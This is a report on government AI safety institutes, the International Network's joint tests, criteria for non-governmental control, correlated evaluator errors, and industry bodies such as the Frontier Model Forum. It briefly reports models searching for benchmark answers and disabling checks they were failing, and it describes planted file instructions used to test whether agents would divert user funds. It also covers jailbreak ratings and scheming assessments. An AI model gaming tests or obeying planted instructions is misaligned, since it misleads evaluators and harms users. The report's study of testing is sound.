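# Non-governmental AI safety networks and their relation to government AI safety institutes

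## What government AI safety institutes are and what they do

A government AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and advises its government about them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union linked their institutes in an international network. Companies, independent testing organisations, universities and civil-society groups have built their own networks. Much of their work looks similar to that of the government institutes, since both test models for dangerous abilities, write testing guidance and judge whether developers take enough care. Whether the two kinds of body help each other, duplicate each other's work or fill each other's gaps depends first on what the government institutes do.

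Some government AI safety institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department, has had three names in three years, so this report calls it "the US institute".

### The vocabulary of testing

The institutes mostly test models. A model is the trained program that turns a prompt into text, images or actions, and a frontier model is one at or near the limit of what current AI can do. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments roughly defined the frontier as mainly general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). Because this definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, a frontier model of 2023 is an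 ordinary one now.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are technical measures that developers add to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The simplest evaluation is an exam with an answer key. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which the institutes wrote together, covers harder kinds. In an agentic evaluation, the model gets a long task to finish and tools such as a web browser. A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only internet search. Results also depend on how hard the tester works to bring out a model's abilities (capability elicitation), because a tester who prompts a model badly will underestimate what it can do.

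Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers and look for weaknesses. For instance, they might try to persuade a chatbot to explain how to make a poison when it would normally refuse. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its public release. An outsider can do this only with the developer's permission or a legal power to demand access.

Developers write two further documents and decide what goes into them. A system card is a report that a company publishes alongside a new model, covering test results, known risks, safeguards and sometimes the findings of outside testers. A company safety framework is a standing policy that lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous. It commits the company to certain steps, such as tighter security or a delayed release, if a model reaches those abilities.

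### Definition and functions

Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, when the oldest institutes had existed for less than a year. Their account is dated, but it still clearly describes what the founders had in mind. They looked mainly at the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they called the first wave. They found that all three were technical government bodies with researchers at their core. The institutes focused on the safety of advanced AI, left the use of AI in particular sectors to other agencies, and had no power to regulate. Their resources differed considerably. The UK had put around £100 million and dozens of researchers into its institute, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

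Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in the institutes' lack of regulatory power. It kept the institutes small and quick, spared them some political fights and made it easier for them to work with companies. The researchers also saw the case for combining expertise and regulatory power in one agency, which might write technically sounder rules.

Evaluations were the centre of the work, and around them the authors grouped three core functions: research, standards and cooperation.

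The research was mostly practical. UK AISI tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out sequences of actions on their own in ways people might struggle to control. It also tested how easily users could get around the models' safeguards, and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

Araujo and colleagues distinguished developing standards from setting them. Developing a standard means working out good practice and writing it down, as the US institute did in its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. Setting a standard means turning such guidance into actionable, often enforceable rules, which only a few institutes planned to do. In Britain, that task stayed with the AI Standards Hub, under the Alan Turing Institute.

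The institutes fostered cooperation by acting as go-betweens for governments, companies, academics and civil society. UK AISI, for example, ran the first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair.

Very little of this work is done only by governments. Companies and a few non-profit research groups had begun safety evaluations in late 2022 and early 2023, before any institute existed, and older organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization were preparing to write AI standards. Araujo and colleagues responded to the criticism that institutes are redundant by arguing that independent evaluators could not keep up with industry by themselves, that institutes brought speed and expertise to the slow process of setting standards, and that some redundancy is useful as an extra line of defence. The last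 point supports having several testers, but does not establish which of them should be governments.

### How the institutes multiplied and changed their names

The British institute grew out of a task force that the government announced in April 2023 to focus on the most advanced models. The UK and the US both announced institutes at the Bletchley summit that November. TIME later reported that the institutes were meant to give governments the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of cutting-edge models. Japan followed in February 2024.

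A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the statement as the founding document of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not join the network, and Kenya took the last membership place. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and launched the network, with the United States as its first chair.

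In 2025 the UK and US institutes and the international network dropped the word "safety" from their names. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave CAISI the job of developing ways to measure and improve the security of AI systems and of helping industry write voluntary standards. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records this in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government attributed this change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in its press release, *Efforts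 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The institutes' daily work, which is still about testing, has changed less than the new names might suggest. Australia, Canada and Singapore still call theirs AI safety institutes. But the description from 2024 fits the US institute less well. It no longer has a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its staff, under yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

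### The International Network

The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The UK has been coordinator since December 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET* lists four priorities that the members agreed on at the launch: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development.

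The members have run three joint tests, which were more about testing methods than about the models. For the first, in October and November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the three teams' scores on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points, although they had used nearly the same approach. The teams shared code and logs and traced the gap to small differences in how the software read the model's answers and how much text it let the model write while reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

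The teams gave the same model the same reading-comprehension questions but deliberately varied their prompts. The US team spent extra time on the instructions and had the model reason step by step, and got a score of 82.7. With simpler prompts, Singapore got 77.5 and the UK 73.3. This is relevant to the worry about duplication because a second test of the same model can expose an error in the first, or show how far a score depends on the tester, but only if both teams document what they did.

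In the second exercise, from February 2025, the members tested two more downloadable models with prompts in ten languages to see how well the models followed safety rules outside English. They wrote 6,000 new translated prompts and also ran more than 130,000 prompts on cybersecurity, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

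The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on cybersecurity led by the UK and one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information led by Singapore. In Singapore's strand, the teams gave two models tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but had a hidden instruction planted in a file, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A model failed if it obeyed the planted instruction or refused the harmless task outright. Two other models graded the results, and human annotators made their own judgements so that the teams could see how often the automatic graders were wrong. Nine members took part, but not the United States, which had helped to lead the first exercise.

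In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, written for third-party evaluators outside government who test models for businesses and governments. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) does the grading. The Network advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, and to avoid tests so easy that all the best models score alike. Evaluators should also keep full logs, start with small trial runs, and read transcripts for signs of cheating, since models have searched for benchmark answers online and disabled checks that they were failing. If a model remarks that it seems to be under test, the evaluator should report that next to the score.

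The document has large gaps. It leaves out red-teaming, agentic evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, even though interpretation was part of the Network's own priorities in 2024. Independent evaluators still have to look elsewhere for guidance on how worrying a high score is. Even so, ten governments have worked to help outside testers improve, which suggests that institutes and independent evaluators are not simply rivals.

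Only governments are members of the Network, but outside bodies may take part in its meetings. Leading AI developers, academics, civil-society leaders and scientists from non-member governments joined the San Francisco meeting in 2024. Companies and technical organisations sent representatives to San Diego in December 2025. Industry leaders and civil-society organisations attended again in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They seem to come as guests, since no right to attend or vote appears in the official accounts of these meetings. Two philanthropies and the AI Safety Fund, a joint venture of AI developers and philanthropic partners, also contributed $4.25 million of the more than $11 million in research funding that accompanied the Network's launch.

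### Access by agreement

Anyone can test a model with downloadable weights, as the institutes did in their first two joint exercises. Unreleased frontier models, however, are kept on the developer's computers, and most institutes have no legal way to compel access, so they need the company's permission.

In the United States the agreements are formal. The US institute announced the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It signed three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), these agreements let the institute evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with their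 safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can learn more about a model's knowledge from these versions because they refuse fewer questions.

Being part of a government probably helps in these negotiations. Araujo and colleagues argued that companies have a reason to cooperate, since refusal could bring stricter enforcement later, and that institutes may also draw on sensitive information from other agencies that a private group would not get. But a company can still decline. In 2024 journalists reported that some companies had failed to give UK AISI the access it sought, though the institute denied this. Critics also worried that a friendly voluntary arrangement might weaken support for regulation.

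When one institute gets access to a model, the other nine do not necessarily get it too. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to UK AISI before releasing it in 2024, and UK AISI shared its results with the US institute. Araujo and colleagues expected Japan, and perhaps Canada and the EU, to rely similarly on British and American testing, but noted that companies might object if sensitive data about their models moved freely between countries. The EU is now the clearest exception to voluntary access, because its AI Office has legal powers over developers. An institute without such powers has to ask the company for an unreleased model, just as an independent evaluator does.

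## What makes a network non-governmental, and four ways it can relate to an institute

A government institute and a private evaluator differ in who controls them. Access to unreleased models does not distinguish them if both have to ask the company for it. It can be hard to tell who controls an organization, because some charities get most of their money from the state and some associations with private members need a ministry's approval to exist.

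### What counts as a network

Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance*, define a network as three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a shared goal as well as their own. No member owns or employs the others, and members follow the network's rules voluntarily. Some AI safety groups consist of individual scientists, so "network" here means a standing arrangement among organisations or experts to work together on AI safety.

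A single organisation is not a network, however many partners it has, because one management directs its staff. It can still belong to a network or run one. Evaluators that work alone matter for the comparison with government institutes because they do much of the same testing. The signatories of an open letter become a network only if they go on working together after signing. A consultation list is not a network either, because a government agency sets the questions and picks the people, who answer separately and may never meet.

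A contractor is paid to do a job that a client has chosen. The boundary between a contractor and a network is less sharp, because Provan and Kenis also count networks that a government has mandated or contracted. A reasonable test is whether the members share a goal that would outlast the contract.

Networks also differ in who runs them. All the members may decide together, one member may lead, or a separate body such as a secretariat may handle the administration. A network of private laboratories led by a ministry could be largely governmental. The International Network, made up of ten government institutes, is plainly governmental.

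### Four questions about control

A network is non-governmental if no government has the final say over it. Four questions help determine this: who founded it, who pays for it, who decides what it publishes, and who can close it.

Statisticians who compile national accounts decide whether an organisation belongs to the government sector by looking at who controls it. Under the United Nations draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, a chamber of commerce that businesses control counts as a market producer, while one that the state controls belongs to general government. Both may be non-profit associations, so legal form does not settle whether an organisation is non-governmental.

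ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, shows that an organization can be private in legal form but under public control. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a non-profit corporation whose board a US agency originally appointed, although the agency mostly left it alone. Under the EU accounting rules described in the European Commission's *The Government Accounts*, the right to appoint or veto a majority of the board is enough to establish public control. By that standard, the early ICANN was a public body. The United States later gave up its role, and the board became accountable to the internet's stakeholders.

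An organisation's founder is usually easy to identify but is the least useful evidence of whether it is non-governmental. Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu (2019), in *Conceptualizing Government-Organized Non-Governmental Organizations*, give the example of the March of Dimes, an American health charity that began in Franklin Roosevelt's White House and later became independent. They also consider the opposite case, in which a government adopts a privately founded group and starts to appoint its leaders. They therefore give more weight to an organisation's current relationship with government than to its origins.

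Funding is better evidence, but it can also mislead. The UN draft lists five possible signs that a government controls a non-profit:

- it appoints the officers
- the founding document gives it other powers over the non-profit's policy
- a contract gives it such powers
- it provides most of the money
- it bears most of the financial risk.

Government funding alone does not give the state control of a non-profit that can still largely set its own programme, for instance by breaking a contract and accepting the consequences. The United Nations' *Enabling NPIs To Be Identified Throughout the Accounts* reports that a task force proposed dropping the words "mainly financed by government" from the definition, because financing does not always bring control.

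The terms of funding may matter more than the amount. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who controlled the resources behind twelve African AI evaluation projects. They treated a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for the funded period, but free computing credits as only partly the evaluator's, since the provider might withdraw them.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) goes further in separating money from influence. It proposes an independent body that would judge AI companies' answers about who controls them. AI laboratories and asset owners would pay a levy into a pooled account run at arm's length, with two years of funding committed before the first judgement. A funder could see a judgement early only if it was the organisation under review.

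The UN's five signs do not include editorial control, meaning the power to decide what the public learns about an evaluation. The UN draft's rules for corporations also set aside technical judgements. For example, a government may set the airworthiness criteria for a company that certifies aircraft, but the company's decision on each aircraft does not count as government-controlled. This suits national accounts, which are concerned with general policy. An AI evaluator's main product, however, is its verdict on a particular model, so it matters greatly who can change, delay or suppress that verdict. Such power can take mundane forms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment. A ministry with the same control could also undermine it.

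The UN draft treats it as a sign of government control if a non-profit needs the government's approval to dissolve itself or change its constitution, unless general regulations require that approval. A funder can also close a body or stop its work informally by letting a grant lapse, and a developer can end an evaluation by withdrawing the model. Adan and colleagues found that African evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access behind them, had at most partial independence.

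### Three invented bodies

The table applies the four questions to three bodies, all invented.

| | Company association | Charity on state grants | University coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded it? | Six AI developers | A group of researchers | Five universities |
| Who pays for it? | The developers, through fees | A ministry, which covers 80 per cent of the budget | The universities |
| Who decides what it publishes? | A board of company staff | The charity's trustees | An academic committee |
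| Who can close it? | The developers, by a vote | The trustees, though the charity could not survive long without the ministry | The ministry, by withdrawing its approval |

The company association is non-governmental on every count, but asking the same four questions about companies instead of governments shows that it is not independent of the companies. Outside evaluators and auditors can have the same problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside evaluations usually happen because a frontier company has opted in or is paying, and that the company controls the terms either way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses limiting the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client to 10 or 15 per cent, but concedes that auditors might struggle to stay below such limits because there are so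 few frontier companies.

The state funds the charity, but the charity's trustees decide what to publish. It is non-governmental as long as the trustees can publish a report that embarrasses the ministry and still expect fair consideration when the grant is up for renewal. A five-year grant would make this more believable than an annual one. If the grant agreement let the ministry approve reports before publication, the ministry would have the final say, and the charity would be closer to a contractor.

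The university coalition is the hardest to classify. Private or at least autonomous institutions founded it, pay for it and write its reports, but a ministry can shut it down. How much this matters depends on the kind of approval the coalition needs. If every association in the country has to register under the same law, we learn little about this coalition from its registration. If the ministry approved this coalition specially and can withdraw its approval over an unwelcome finding, the academics may avoid such findings without being told to, even if the ministry never uses that power.

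Under the UN draft, such decisions are a matter of judgement, and a single sign of control can sometimes be enough. When the answers conflict, it seems right to give most weight to who controls publication and who can close the network. Founding and funding matter mainly because they can bring power over publication and closure. Borderline cases include China's AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

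None of this establishes whether a body is accountable, meaning that someone can question its conduct, judge it and impose consequences. A completely non-governmental network may be accountable to nobody except its members.

### Complement, duplication, overlap and substitution

A network can relate to a government institute in four ways. The relation depends on the task, so the two may duplicate each other's work on cybersecurity tests while one stands in for the other on biology.

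| Relation | Definition | What an observer would see | If one body stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | The work of each body makes the other's more useful | Each body uses the other's results, tools or access | The other body's work would become less useful |
| Duplication | Two bodies answer the same question with the same access and methods, so the second answer adds little | Question, access, method and audience are all the same | Little would be lost |
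| Overlap | Two bodies have the same subject in their remit but use different evidence or methods, or serve different audiences | The subject is the same, but access, method or audience differs | The subject would still have coverage, but some evidence or some readers would be lost |
| Substitution | One body does a task because the other does not or cannot | Only one body does the task, and the other lacks the staff, access, powers or will | If the substitute stopped, nobody would do the task unless the other body took it up |

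A university group and a government institute duplicate each other's work if both run the same public set of chemistry questions on the same downloadable model, with the same prompts, and publish the scores for the same readers. If the institute instead tests an unreleased version with its safeguards removed and reports privately to ministers, the two bodies overlap, because they study the same subject but learn different things about it and report to different people.

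Some of these relations can combine. For example, the university group and the institute can overlap and also be complements if the group finds a new way around a model's safeguards, and the institute uses it on the next unreleased model and shares a testing method in return. But duplication and overlap can't both apply to the same task, and substitution requires that only one of the bodies does the task.

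These definitions are stricter than those government auditors use. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, defines duplication as agencies doing the same work or providing the same service to the same people. The guide was written for programmes such as food assistance, where it makes little difference to the recipient which agency provides a meal. In AI testing, the value of a result depends on how the tester got it, so the definition has to include access and method.

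We can rarely observe directly what would happen if one body stopped, but we sometimes get a hint. The US institute stayed out of the International Network's third joint test, and the other nine members ran it anyway. The exercise evidently did not depend on the Americans, but we can't tell from this which mistakes an American team might have caught.

People also disagree about how bad duplication is. *Safer together*, an essay about the International Network, suggests that institutes could recognise each other's evaluations, so that a model tested in one country would not need the same test in another, saving money for both institutes and developers. The essay also favours some specialisation, but warns that relying too much on a partner could badly harm an institute, since political changes might end the cooperation. Kerry and colleagues are less worried about duplication. They see it as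 a set of natural experiments, some of which will succeed and others fail, and value the protection against a single point of failure. GAO also accepts that having several agencies work in one field can be beneficial.

Which side is right in a given case depends partly on whether the second tester would make the same mistakes as the first.

### How much a second test adds

In an invented example, two evaluators test models for a dangerous ability, and each misses it 30 per cent of the time when it is present. How often do both miss it?

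If the evaluators' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss the hazard 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time. If their errors are perfectly correlated, they always miss the same hazards, so both miss 30 per cent of the time and the second test adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5 per cent of the time.

The general formula is

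p² + r·p(1−p)

where p is the chance that each evaluator misses the hazard and r is the correlation between their misses. The first term, p², is the chance of a double miss if the errors are independent. The second term is the extra risk from shared errors. When r is 0 this term vanishes, and when r is 1 the whole expression comes to p, the miss rate of one evaluator alone. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.5, it is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195.

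If there are 1,000 hazards and the first evaluator misses 300, a second evaluator with independent errors would catch 210 of those 300. It would catch 105 if the two evaluators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, and none if the correlation were 1.

*Correlation-Based And-Operations Can Be Copulas* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the formula for two events with different probabilities, a and b: ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b)). It shows that a weaker second evaluator can be more useful than a stronger one if its errors are less correlated with the first evaluator's. Suppose the first evaluator misses 30 per cent of hazards. If the second misses half of all hazards but its errors are independent of the first's, together they miss 15 per cent. If the second misses only 30 per cent but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, together they miss 19.5 per cent.

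The correlation can even be negative if each evaluator looks hardest where the other is weak. If each misses 30 per cent of hazards, a correlation of about −0.43 would mean that they never both miss the same one. The calculation leaves out false alarms, though. A second evaluator may add some, which take up time and can delay a harmless model.

Errors can be correlated even when the work is done independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Critics replied that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults.

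AI systems that grade other AI systems have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

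Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent judges, k/(1 + (k−1)r), where k is the number of judges. Nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0 per cent, barely above the 71.8 per cent of its best member. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cautions that the ratio applies only to these models and tasks. It cannot be carried over to institutes and networks, whose staff can investigate and argue with each other.

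Still, the result matters for them because they often use a language model to grade answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge accepts wrong answers when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. An institute and an outside evaluator that use the same grader would both have this bias, even if they had no contact, and comparing their scores would not reveal it. According to research summarised in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), an error that all the evaluators share remains after averaging and does not show up in their scores.

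Shared benchmarks, staff and funders can all make evaluation bodies' errors more alike. Two bodies that use the same benchmark share its wrong answers and gaps. Staff who trained together, or who move from one body to the other, may try the same techniques to bring out a model's abilities and overlook the same alternatives. A shared funder has a less direct effect. If one foundation pays for most of the tests in a field, a hazard that does not interest it may go untested. These mechanisms are plausible, but the experiments above did not measure them in real evaluation bodies.

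Repeating a test with the same method is still somewhat useful. But the three institutes that compared mathematics scores in 2024 noticed their error only because their software differed slightly. With identical code, they would probably all have got the same wrong score.

This is a problem for common testing guidance, which can make each evaluator better but also more like the others. The two invented evaluators each missed 30 per cent of hazards and, because their errors were independent, both missed the same hazard 9 per cent of the time. If they adopted the same methods and the correlation between their errors rose to 0.5, each would have to cut its own miss rate to below 16 per cent to keep them from missing more hazards together than before.

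## Industry networks

Six American technology companies fund and run the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, about three months before Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These dates come from the Forum's *Publications*, which also shows that the Forum was a founding member of the US institute's consortium of outside organisations in February 2024.

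### How the Forum works

The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it, it does not lobby, and a board of members' representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its revenue at $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Each member company has one seat on the board, and four of the six board members have job titles in policy or public affairs. When the founders announced the Forum, they promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's current description of its governance does not mention an advisory board.

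To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company can therefore qualify without having the best current model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires a company to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks and to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. The company's safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release, and it must support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. In June 2026, the members were still the original four companies plus Amazon and Meta. Nvidia and xAI were not members, although Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'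 safety commitments* reported that both signed the White House's safety accord that September.

The Forum has five workstreams, on biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and company safety frameworks. They mostly produce guidance. The biology workstream, for instance, brought together company and outside experts every two months, and in March 2025 it proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers, for release to the public, for trusted experts only, and to be kept private.

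More recently, the Frontier Model Forum introduced a rating system for jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how the system combines scores in four categories: how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the system to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. A company could use the ratings to decide which jailbreak to fix first.

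### Sharing information between competitors

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 and a longer brief from May 2026 explain most of the process.

First, a member finds a vulnerability, a threat or a "capability of concern". Vulnerabilities are weaknesses such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. Capabilities of concern include helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

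The member then shares the finding with the other signatories through the Forum's confidential channel. The Forum designed legal and technical rules for this channel because the members are competitors who need to protect their intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the only nine purposes for which recipients may use shared information. All relate to safety or security, and they include improving safeguards, evaluations and threat detection. For example, if one company shares a way of phrasing requests that gets its model to write malware, the other five can try it on their own models and train them to resist it, but they can't use the information to build a better coding product.

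The Forum also uses the shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for requests that could have either harmless or harmful purposes.

According to the February update, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and safety protocols, which has helped them improve their models. The update gives no numbers and describes no specific fix, so outsiders can't tell whether the channel has prevented much harm.

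Governments do not appear to receive anything through the exchange. In May 2026 the Forum described it as a pilot among its six members and said it was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". In February the Forum had said it would put other frontier companies first and add further channels, including to governments, "as needed". Yet its founders had tasked it with setting up ways to share information among companies, governments and others.

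Governments can still learn some of the same things directly from companies. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a congressional subcommittee that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to the US institute. An institute with five such channels might hear about five jailbreaks but find it harder to notice that all five were versions of one attack, since each company decides what to pass on. The Forum's pooled information could therefore complement the institute's work, but at present only the companies benefit from it.

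### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also awards research grants through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million joint initiative of its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. The donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11.

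The Frontier Model Forum's annual report describes two of the funded projects in detail. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can help someone in a laboratory troubleshoot practical problems in virus research. Its 322 questions include photographs and microscope images. Nemesys Insights developed a framework with about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, covering the steps an attacker would have to complete.

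The virology test is available to regulators and academics as well as company safety teams. This makes it a fairly clear complement to the work of the government institutes, which can run it on models that SecureBio may never see. But any mistakes in its questions would also affect the institutes' results.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, first managed the fund. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Forum took over. An association of developers now manages grants to researchers who build tests for those developers' models. The virology test suggests that at least some of the grants are good. The worry is that other projects, such as studies of whether companies keep their safety promises, may go unfunded.

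### When members want outside assessors

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a technical report on third-party assessments, which distinguishes three uses for them.

An assessor can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, checking whether they measure the right thing, or checking whether the results support the developer's conclusions. For example, a developer might test a model's hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model searches a practice system for hidden text. The assessor would ask whether success shows real hacking ability or just skill at puzzles.

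Robustness assessments use different methods from the developer's. The Forum cites METR, which has its own tasks for measuring how well models do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs of scheming in models. Assessors may also attack the safeguards directly.

The third use, supplementation, is closer to contracting. The company hires outside specialists to design tests or provide extra staffing during a busy period, and these specialists don't usually judge the company's own assessment.

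Confirmation can catch mistakes in how a company ran its tests, but it uses the company's approach and so shares many of its blind spots. Robustness assessments are more likely to find a hazard the company missed, because their different methods should make them less likely to repeat the company's errors.

The Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, or when a developer is using a new kind of safeguard. Outside assessors may also help in specialised or classified areas where the developer lacks data or expertise. The Forum does not say that every frontier model needs outside assessment, and it thinks a narrow check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from the thresholds. In each case the developer chooses when to involve assessors and how deeply.

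A company with a bad test may underestimate how close its model is to a threshold and wrongly decide that it needs little outside checking.

The Forum also recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting model weights and training data. This gives assessors much less access than embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and have nearly the same access as its staff. There are good security reasons for limits, since a leaked model could be dangerous. But the report doesn't include a recommendation that members let assessors publish their findings, which would add little security risk if the assessors left out dangerous details.

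### A comment to the US institute

The Forum lists five public comments, all submitted to American government bodies. On 9 March 2026, it responded to the US institute's request for information about the security of AI agents.

There is no clear evidence that this comment changed a government document. NIST, the institute's parent agency, had already announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, so the comment can't have prompted it. In June Meserole referred to "recent and forthcoming guidance from NIST" on the subject but didn't credit the Forum with any of it.

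The Forum published its own brief on agent security on 3 June. The brief divides agent security into four layers: the model, the software built around it (the harness), the environment in which the agent runs, and the outside tools it can use. If NIST later adopted this division and cited the Forum, that would be good evidence of influence. Similar wording alone would be weaker evidence, because security experts often arrive at the same ideas independently or borrow them from older cybersecurity guidance.

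NIST's website also hosts the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response*, which summarizes the Forum's views on information sharing. Hosting the document does not show that NIST agreed with it.

### MLCommons and its public benchmark

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities, best known for MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computers run AI. It has well over a hundred members and, unlike the Forum, does not require them to have a frontier model. The Open Secure AI Alliance, another industry group, had more than 120 members when it proposed a set of guidelines in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

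In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat systems that it later developed further with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. To create the benchmark, a working group agreed on 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide, weapons of mass destruction, privacy and bad medical or legal advice, and then defined an unacceptable answer in each.

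The first version had about 24,000 prompts. Developers could practise on half of them, while MLCommons kept the other half hidden for official tests so that companies couldn't train their models on the exact prompts. In an official test, the system answers each prompt once, and a group of specially trained language models checks whether each answer breaks the rules.

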